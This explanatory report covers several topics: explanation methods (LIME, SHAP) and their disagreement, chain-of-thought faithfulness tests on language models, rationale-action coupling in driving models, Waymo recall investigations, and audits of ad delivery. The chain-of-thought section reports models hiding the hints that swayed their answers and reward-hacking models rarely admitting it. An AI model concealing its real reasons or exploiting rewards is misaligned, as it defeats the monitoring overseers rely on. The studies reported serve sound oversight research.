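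This is good evidence that a dishonest company could pass an audit based on these explanations. It doesn't show how often the explanations mislead when nobody is trying to deceive, although an honest model may also give odd outputs on records unlike any in its training data. An auditor with real records could have detected the biased rule without any explanation, because in the COMPAS data the rule gave every African-American defendant one prediction and everyone else the other. Researchers were still proposing defences for LIME and SHAP in 2025, such as the one in *SHLIME* (2025).

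### When explanation methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations disagree about whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

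The researchers defined several measures of agreement. The simplest is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. If LIME's top three are income, debt and age, and SHAP's are income, debt and postcode, their agreement is two thirds. Stricter measures also compare the features' order or whether each one raises or lowers the output. In tests on four datasets, six popular methods often disagreed. The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

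Some disagreement between explanation methods is expected because they measure different things. A gradient measures how a tiny change in an input affects the model's output, while a Shapley value measures a feature's contribution to the output relative to a background dataset, so both can be correct and still rank the features differently.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would make the explanations easier to use, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement can also be a warning. The classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor who ran both would have had a reason to investigate.

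### Whether language models mention what influenced them

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is much easier to read than a table of Shapley values. To test whether it is faithful, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers check whether this influence appears in the chain of thought.

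Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so detail did not indicate faithfulness. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

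*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A Claude model then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint and acknowledged it. By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 70% of cases, with rates from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't consistently more faithful.

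Young also used a second check, which counted the hint as acknowledged if certain keywords appeared and sent the remaining cases to three other models. The two checks gave very different results for some hints:

| Hint | Claude judge | Keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
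| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model's output might mention that a professor favours C, then present C as the result of the model's own working. The keyword check would count that as an acknowledgement, while the Claude judge might not. Neither check can measure what determined the answer.

The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A score from one of these tests therefore shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

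The results also depend heavily on which part of the output the researchers check. In a rough keyword count, the hints appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as the models suppressing their acknowledgement of the hints. Part of it may have a simpler explanation. The prompt told the models to select one option, so they had little reason to discuss anything else in the final answer. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

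*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary language models do. But the rate depends on the kind of cue. Young describes a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

An unfaithful chain of thought can still be worth monitoring. If a model writes down its intention to cheat even half the time, a monitor that reads the text will catch some of the cheating. But this is not enough to argue that the model is safe, because if a troubling reason does not appear in the text, that is only weak evidence that it did not influence the output.

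### Driving models that write a rationale

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, now write a reason such as "slow down for the pedestrian" before they output a planned trajectory. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained such models with and without written reasoning and found that removing the reasoning barely affected their planning scores. Removing information about the car's own motion and its route reduced the scores a lot. This shows that a model can learn to plan without the text, but a model trained with the text might still rely on it.

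Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the trajectories of four finished models depend on the reasons the models write. They let each model write its reason, edited the text and had the model produce a trajectory from the edited version. In some edits, another language model changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". In others, they deleted the text. For comparison, they also blanked the camera images.

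The table shows the average distance, in metres, between the original trajectory and the new one. A harmless rewording can also shift the trajectory slightly, so the researchers subtracted that shift from the results for the text edits.

| Model and dataset | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
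| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.64 | under 0.01 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. For ORION, changing the decision had no more effect than rewording it. Nvidia's two Alpamayo models responded more to the meaning, but even for Alpamayo-1.5 the effect was only a fifth as large as that of blanking the cameras.

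A car can be driving correctly even if it responds only weakly to edited text. If someone changes the text to "the path is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should ignore the text. But if the car would have ignored a sentence, that sentence can't be the reason it braked.

The researchers also compared the direction each model stated with the side on which its unedited trajectory ended. For AutoVLA, the two matched in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. They matched in only 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance. So AutoVLA's text usually describes its trajectory correctly, even though changing the text has little effect on the trajectory. The images and route instructions may determine both.

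The Alpamayo result may be partly due to how the test measures direction. These models often describe small adjustments, such as nudging right to pass a stopped truck. On a road that bends left, a car could nudge right and still end up to the left of its initial heading. The test would be fairer if it compared the trajectory with the centre of the lane.

In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to remove the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the models base their descriptions on the images. But the new trajectory didn't always follow the new text. The paper gives examples of this but doesn't report how often it happened.

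*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about what was influencing a car in recorded street scenes. For example, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds at a junction, while a van parked beside the road is irrelevant. The best model answered 71% correctly, compared with about 46% for random guessing. Four models scored below the guessing rate, perhaps partly because the researchers marked unreadable answers as wrong.

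The models that answered the questions best were not clearly better at predicting the human driver's path. The correlation between a model's accuracy on the questions and its trajectory error was −0.1. With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory rationales for one scene, and its trajectory didn't change. A larger experiment by Manalu and colleagues found some effect on average for the same model, so one scene isn't enough to draw a conclusion from.

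### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity instead of its text. A common first step is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input. If a probe can detect whether a pedestrian is in view, the network's activity must contain that information. Young notes that some studies have used probes to look for information about an answer's correctness that the chain of thought leaves out. But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. For example, a driving model might represent the colour of every car without colour ever affecting its steering.

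Researchers test whether a network uses the information a probe detects by changing the network's internal activity and observing the output. The study that traced subliminal learning to a single direction in a model's activity used this method. Its result is stronger evidence than a model's written reason for its output because the researchers manipulated the supposed cause and observed the effect. Engineers could try the same with a braking model by removing the direction that a probe associates with pedestrians.

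If the car then stopped braking for pedestrians, the engineers would have confirmed that the direction matters in the scenes they tested. They still wouldn't know what else affects braking or whether the direction works the same way at night. Removing the direction might also disturb other information that overlaps with it, which would make the direction seem more important than it is.

The main limitation for safety is that researchers usually have to choose a concept before they can look for it. To train a probe for reflective clothing, for example, engineers need labelled images of people wearing it, and they could test the car on those images directly. The probe could help explain a failure that such a test revealed, but it would be unlikely to reveal an omission that nobody had considered.

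### The case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models, whose calculations a person can follow, instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches 90% of the time, users don't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. The experiment by Slack and colleagues supports her concern, since LIME's explanations did not show the rule that determined every real decision.

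She also gives a reason to expect that accurate interpretable models often exist. Many datasets allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large, varied collection probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a conjecture but gives examples from practice. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for an opaque model and an explanation, yet interpretable models performed just as well. In a project on New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results helped her team find errors in the data and make better predictions.

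Those examples use tables of meaningful features. Critics reply that interpretable models lose accuracy on images and language, where a single pixel or word fragment means little. Rudin's answer for images is a prototype network. To identify a bird, the network compares parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. The explanation is faithful because it describes the calculation that determines the output. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were built from.

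The prototype network is a counterexample to the claim that interpretability always reduces accuracy on images, but only its last step is interpretable. The network also learns what counts as similar, so a person can see that it matched two birds' throats but not whether it did so by colour, texture or background blur. Identifying birds is also much simpler than driving. The methods that did best on real streets after training on video-game images relied on very large pretrained models, and none of the evidence here shows that an interpretable model could match them. The objection that interpretability reduces accuracy is therefore weak for credit scoring but still strong for camera-based systems, and probably just as strong for a brand-safety classifier that has to understand slang.

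Rudin suggests that governments could ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. For driving, the milder proposal seems more practical, and it would provide the missing comparison of accuracy between opaque and interpretable models. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* treats online advertising as a low-stakes use where opaque models are acceptable. That seems right for shoe advertisements, but less so for job advertisements.

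Others object that tested performance matters more than explanation. Passengers don't need to know how a car recognises a child, they argue, as long as it has stopped for children in enough representative tests. Several of the experiments support this view. Testing the biased classifier on real records would have exposed its bias when LIME and SHAP did not, and the driving models' written reasons were a poor guide to what would change their trajectories.

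Tests are often unrepresentative, and for fatal crashes nobody can run enough of them. Rudin describes a medical network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. With this shortcut, the network would probably have kept scoring well in further tests at the same hospital. Rudin argues that an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed the problem. Even an incomplete or partly unfaithful explanation could have been enough, because researchers could have checked whether the network relied on the word by covering it and running the network again.

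## Recalls and investigations of driverless cars

When a driverless car makes a dangerous mistake on a public road, its maker usually has to explain the mistake to a regulator, and part of the explanation becomes public. In the United States, a company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. The process counts as a recall even when the company fixes the defect with a remote software update, sometimes before filing the report.

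NHTSA can also open its own investigations, including a "recall query" to check whether a remedy worked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order a recall. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues and can restrict the permits that driverless cars need in that state.

### Closed freeway lanes

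Waymo started sending its robotaxis onto freeways in November 2025, first in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first incursion that Waymo lists was on 11 April 2026, when a robotaxi in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone. The same thing happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its robotaxis' awareness of closures and response to them, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

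On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. A passenger, Elliot Slade, said that his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police ahead. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood, according to WCBI's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 17 June it filed a recall of 3,871 cars, its second recall in just over a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026).

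Waymo attributed the problem to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These faults need different fixes. A car that recognises the closure but enters it to avoid a merging truck, for example, needs different priorities, but changing priorities won't help a car that never recognises the closure. Waymo stated that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, but it used "and/or" for the seven Bay Area cars. Both faults may have occurred there, or the engineers may not have known which one did.

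Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended on 2 July, describes a software remedy that recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. The software also responds better to emergency vehicles in construction zones. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff do more for a car that enters one. According to the report, Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

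The incursions resumed in the autumn. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three robotaxis drove into a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles in San Francisco and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

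The patrol vehicles were carrying out a traffic break. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes this as a patrol car weaving slowly across all lanes with its lights on so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in traffic so crews can clear debris or an accident. A car that gets past the police could reach people who believe the road ahead is empty.

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers were present (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). According to CBS News, the DMV also noted that the new incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The ban will last until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect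 and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 cars. It is keeping the cars off freeways while engineers work on a permanent remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these closed-lane incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

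The June remedy did not eliminate incursions, but the counts are not enough to tell whether it made them rarer. Waymo listed 13 incursions over 38 days in the spring and 11 incidents over 40 days in the autumn. The spring count is probably incomplete, because Waymo also referred to "other events" without listing them. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, and by the autumn its fleet was larger and freeway service had expanded to Austin. To compare the two periods, outsiders would need to know how many closed lanes the cars approached in each, but neither the filings nor the press reports give that number.

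After the June recall, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that such failures call Waymo's validation of quick fixes into question. He asked why the company hadn't treated those fixes as recalls from the start, and whether it had made others that the public doesn't know about. He also wondered whether fixes had become harder because of a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which a network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions without separately programmed steps in between. That is plausible, because retraining can change a lot in a network, but the recall report gives no information about the design of the software at fault.

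### Stopped school buses

Waymo was more specific about why its cars drove past school buses. The first known incident occurred in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. A robotaxi came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near students getting off, turned left around it and drove past the stop arm. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes this sequence and shows the agency learned of the incident from a media report.

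Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the cause. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

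According to Waymo, the feature for priority vehicles had existed before the release without causing this behaviour. The fault appeared only when the cars used the feature with the new predictions. Engineers could therefore have tested the prediction method separately, found it more accurate on average and still missed the fault. The cars' good behaviour around school buses before the update was also poor evidence about the new version.

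Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, after noticing that cars were passing stopped buses more often. The company installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation". The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses improperly, but Waymo didn't include those rates in the filing.

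The Austin school district documented 19 incidents. Five happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked the company to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The agency did so because most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025, the date by which every car had the correction. It also wants to identify what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The NTSB had opened its own investigation earlier in the year.

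The correction did not stop the cars from passing school buses, but it may have made them do so less often. The old software was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, whereas nearly a year passed between the correction and the query. If the cars had passed 20 stopped buses in those two months and 30 in the next twelve, most incidents would have come after the correction even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 2.5. People may also report more incidents once they know about a problem.

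In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA required Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. If investigators also had the dates of those encounters, they could calculate the failure rate before and after the correction. They would still need to examine each later incident, because even after engineers had fixed the original fault, a car could pass a stopped bus for a different reason, such as failing to detect the stop arm.

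### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the fault was that on faster roads a car might slow but not stop after detecting such water. Better detection alone would not have solved this, since the car had already detected the hazard.

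Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive that same day, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. It recalled 3,791 cars in May but had not finished developing a permanent remedy. NHTSA noted this in its reply and required Waymo to amend its report when it had one.

The temporary limits were apparently not enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. In February, the company had shown its World Model generating a flooded street, so its engineers had access to simulated floods. The recall report doesn't mention whether they tested the car's software in such a scene or, if so, whether the simulated car stopped.

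### Police hand signals

Recall 26E087, filed on the same day as the second closed-lane recall, concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. Before a crash on 8 May 2026, a robotaxi stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection appeared clear, so the robotaxi moved forward and hit a vehicle that had emerged from behind a large obstruction. The fullest account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car enthusiast site AutoSpies, but The Straits Times also reports that the officer was temporarily out of view.

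Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report of what may be the same crash. Waymo reported that one of its cars collided with a passenger car at 8 mph in May 2026, at an Austin intersection where police were directing traffic, with property damage and no injuries. The exact day is redacted, so the match is uncertain.

The cause is specific enough that engineers can test for it. They can have an officer stop the car, hide the officer behind a passing truck and see whether the car stays put. They can repeat this with different vehicles and distances, and vary how long the officer is hidden. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It is too early to judge whether the update worked.

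Engineers can't verify a fix like this until someone decides what the car should do. According to AutoSpies, the recall became public only in November partly because NHTSA and Waymo had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. The car should clearly stay stopped when a van hides an officer for two seconds, but it's less clear what it should do when the officer has left. Hogan raises other cases, such as a person who isn't a police officer waving the car through a red light, or a diversion that would send the car onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. A car could meet every written requirement and still do the wrong thing in one of these situations.

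### Earlier crashes involving Uber and Cruise

Investigators found a similar loss of information in the first fatal collision between a self-driving test car and a pedestrian. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber car with a safety driver struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed what the software had computed in the seconds before impact.

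The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never classified her as a pedestrian. The software normally used an object's past positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever the classification changed. After each change, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement, so it didn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking by another second. Uber had added this delay to prevent hard braking in response to false alarms.

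The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and it removed the braking delay. The company later sold its driverless-car division, so these changes were never tested in a large driverless service.

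Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also published a specific cause after one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had first hit the pedestrian and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled toward the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. In its recall report, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to pull out of traffic after some collisions, and it did so here instead of keeping the car still.

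Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary in such a case. But the California DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company never returned to driverless service, so there was little chance to test the fix on the road. Regulators depend on companies for much of the evidence about a crash, and Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA that left out the most important fact, the dragging.

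### Causes inside the software

A published cause often describes a mistake without explaining why the software made it. A maker could write "failing to recognize the construction zone" whether the training data had too few examples of closures, the simulator always placed cones in neat rows, the map was outdated, or an engineer set a threshold too high.

NHTSA's report form has a separate field for the cause of a defect, but Waymo gave no cause there in its reports on construction zones, school buses and flooding. It put its explanations in the defect descriptions and, for construction zones, in its account of events. The school-bus report has the most detailed explanation. It identifies a software release after which the cars' software wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus, but it doesn't explain why the new prediction method caused that error.

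In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for more detail, including an explanation of each decision that led to a collision or a possible traffic violation. It also requested video showing the car's planned path and the paths it had predicted for other road users. If the video couldn't fully explain the driving, Waymo had to add views of other elements that influenced the decision. Waymo could face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it didn't respond fully.

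Recorded predictions and plans are better evidence than an explanation that another model writes afterwards, because they come from the computation that controlled the car. They could show that the software had predicted that the school bus would pull away. But if a neural network made that prediction, the recording would not show which features of the scene led to it. Investigators could explain so much of the Tempe crash because the discarded history and the braking delay came from explicit rules in the software.

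The letter also covers Waymo's tests and simulations of the behaviour, but none of its twelve numbered requests is specifically for information about the data used to train the system, though Waymo might include this in its account of the causes. Waymo's three recall reports on construction zones, school buses and flooding mention neither training data nor simulated tests. The school-bus report refers to "successful validation" of the correction without stating whether this was in simulation, on a test track or on public roads.

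No public record cited here attributes any of these failures to synthetic data. The incidents after the school-bus correction suggest that Waymo's validation missed something, but they don't show whether a simulator was responsible. To find out, investigators would need the tests that Waymo ran before each release. They could then recreate a failure in the simulator and see whether the same software made the same mistake. If the simulated car stayed stopped for the bus when the real one had driven on, the simulator would have given false confidence. If both drove on, the simulator could have revealed the fault, and the engineers either hadn't tested that situation or had accepted the result.

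### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. It also told The Robot Report that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) explain the method behind an earlier set of figures. They divided the number of crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA, as federal rules require, by the miles its cars had driven without a human driver. For the human benchmark, they used police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates. They included every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault.

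The researchers adjusted the human benchmark to make the comparison fairer. Because Waymo's cars drive more in dense areas, where crashes are common, they gave those areas more weight. They also raised the human count of injury crashes to account for those not reported to the police. Waymo's cars had an estimated 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than the benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

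Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but the study was peer reviewed at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo also publishes data that outsiders can use to repeat much of the analysis. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate comparison that used liability claims, which don't depend on police reports. That comparison covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. Because the two companies worked together, it wasn't a fully independent check either.

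The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road. But the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling.

The size of the benefit is uncertain for several reasons. The study's 56.7 million miles were on surface streets, so it doesn't cover freeways, where the closed-lane failures occurred. Waymo can also withdraw its cars from conditions they handle badly, as it did with floods and then freeways, while the human figures include people who drove in bad weather. Withdrawing the cars is a sensible way to prevent crashes, but it means the benefit comes partly from avoiding difficult driving. Deaths are also too rare for a reliable comparison. At the 2013 American rate, human drivers would cause only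 about two deaths over the nearly 200 million miles that Waymo reports.

Even so, a reduction this large, found in both crash reports and insurance claims, is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets where it operates. None of the recalls contradicts this. The closed-lane incidents in the autumn and the school-bus incidents in the 2025 recall report caused no collisions, so they do not count toward Waymo's crash rate.

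Driverless cars that enter lanes closed for construction could cause collisions, but a fleet's average injury rate would barely reflect the risk. Suppose human drivers would have 30 injury crashes over a certain distance and a robotaxi fleet has 6, a reduction of 80%. Over the same distance, the fleet also enters 11 closed lanes, with a 1 in 50 chance of injuring someone each time. The expected number of additional injury crashes is 11 ÷ 50 = 0.22, which lowers the reduction from 80% to about 79%. The fleet would still be much safer than human drivers overall, but construction workers would face a risk that the fleet's makers might easily have been able to remove.

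Shared software also makes a fleet's mistakes less independent than those of human drivers. A driver who misreads a line of cones doesn't make the next driver more likely to misread it, unless the next driver is following the car in front. But seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, and in the June recall the company estimated that 100% of the affected cars had the defect. Every car that reaches the same cones may make the same mistake until Waymo changes the software or keeps its cars away.

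An average crash rate is the right figure for deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, but a poor guide to whether they can handle specific situations such as a lane closure or a stopped school bus. To judge that, regulators would need to count how often the cars meet each situation and how often they handle it wrongly, then compare their error rate with human drivers'.

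## Outside observation of automated ad placement

No company has to file a recall report when software shows a job ad mostly to men or puts a furniture ad on a page of racial slurs, so most public evidence about automated ad placement comes from outsiders. They buy ads and record who receives them to learn how a platform chooses the audience. They also load web pages and record the ads to learn what content the ads appear beside.

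### How an auction chooses the audience

When someone opens an app that has space for an ad, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers whose chosen audience includes that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule that Meta uses. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

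The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this person is to take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's content.

Suppose an employer bids $10 per click for a job ad, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Suppose also that all the competing ads have the same quality score, so the score doesn't affect which ad wins. The job ad is worth $10 × 2% = $0.20 in an auction for a man and $0.10 in an auction for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth $0.15 for everyone, the job ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, although the employer didn't choose either result. To reach any women, the employer would have to bid more than $15.

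Even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, the auction has turned a twofold difference in clicks into an all-or-nothing difference in who sees the job ad. In practice, the values of rival ads vary between auctions, so the skew is usually partial.

Competition can produce the same result even when the predictions for men and women are identical. Suppose the platform predicts that 2% of each group will click, but the top competing ad is worth $0.15 for men and $0.25 for women because other advertisers pay more to reach women. The job ad again reaches only men. The employer can't tell which explanation is right, because Meta usually bids on the advertiser's behalf and doesn't disclose the individual bids, predictions or quality scores.

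### Paired ads

Researchers can test whether a platform itself skews who sees an ad by running two different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Competition from other advertisers and the mix of people online then affect both ads equally. If one ad still reaches a larger share of men, the platform must have responded to a difference between the ads. The audience doesn't have to be half men, because the researchers compare the ads with each other.

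For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent over $8,500 on such tests on Facebook. They first measured the effect of competition by running identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men for some ads with very low budgets and under 45% men for some with high budgets. This fits the idea that women cost more to reach, so ads with small budgets lose more of the auctions for them. They kept the budget constant in their other tests.

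They then ran an ad for bodybuilding and an ad for cosmetics without targeting either by gender. The audience was over 75% men for the bodybuilding ad and over 90% women for the cosmetics ad. To find out which part of the ads caused the skew, the researchers reduced both to a blank image and a link. The share of men was then 48% for the bodybuilding ad and 40% for the cosmetics ad. Adding the text and headline made little difference, but adding the picture restored the skew.

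The skew was there from the start, which suggests that Facebook did not learn it from users' clicks during the test. When the researchers swapped the pictures after the ads had run for more than six hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men or women clicked.

Another test ruled out users' reactions to the pictures as an explanation. The researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so people saw a white square while the file still contained the image data. When they targeted all US adults, the audience was about 60% men for ads with invisible masculine pictures and about 45% men for ads with invisible feminine ones. Facebook's software was therefore almost certainly classifying the images automatically. Outsiders can rarely get such direct evidence of what influences an opaque system, and this evidence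 didn't depend on a post-hoc explanation being faithful.

The effect also appeared in ads for real jobs and housing. With the same target audience, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was as much as 90% male, and ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Ads for taxi jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black, and the Black share of the audience for housing ads ranged from 51% to 72%.

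Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from location. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, they built an audience of white voters from one group of cities and Black voters from another, so a view in Charlotte, for example, came from a Black voter. They also built a second audience with the cities reversed, in case the cities affected the results. They had to leave out the roughly 10% of views that came from outside the chosen areas.

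### What paired ads can and cannot establish

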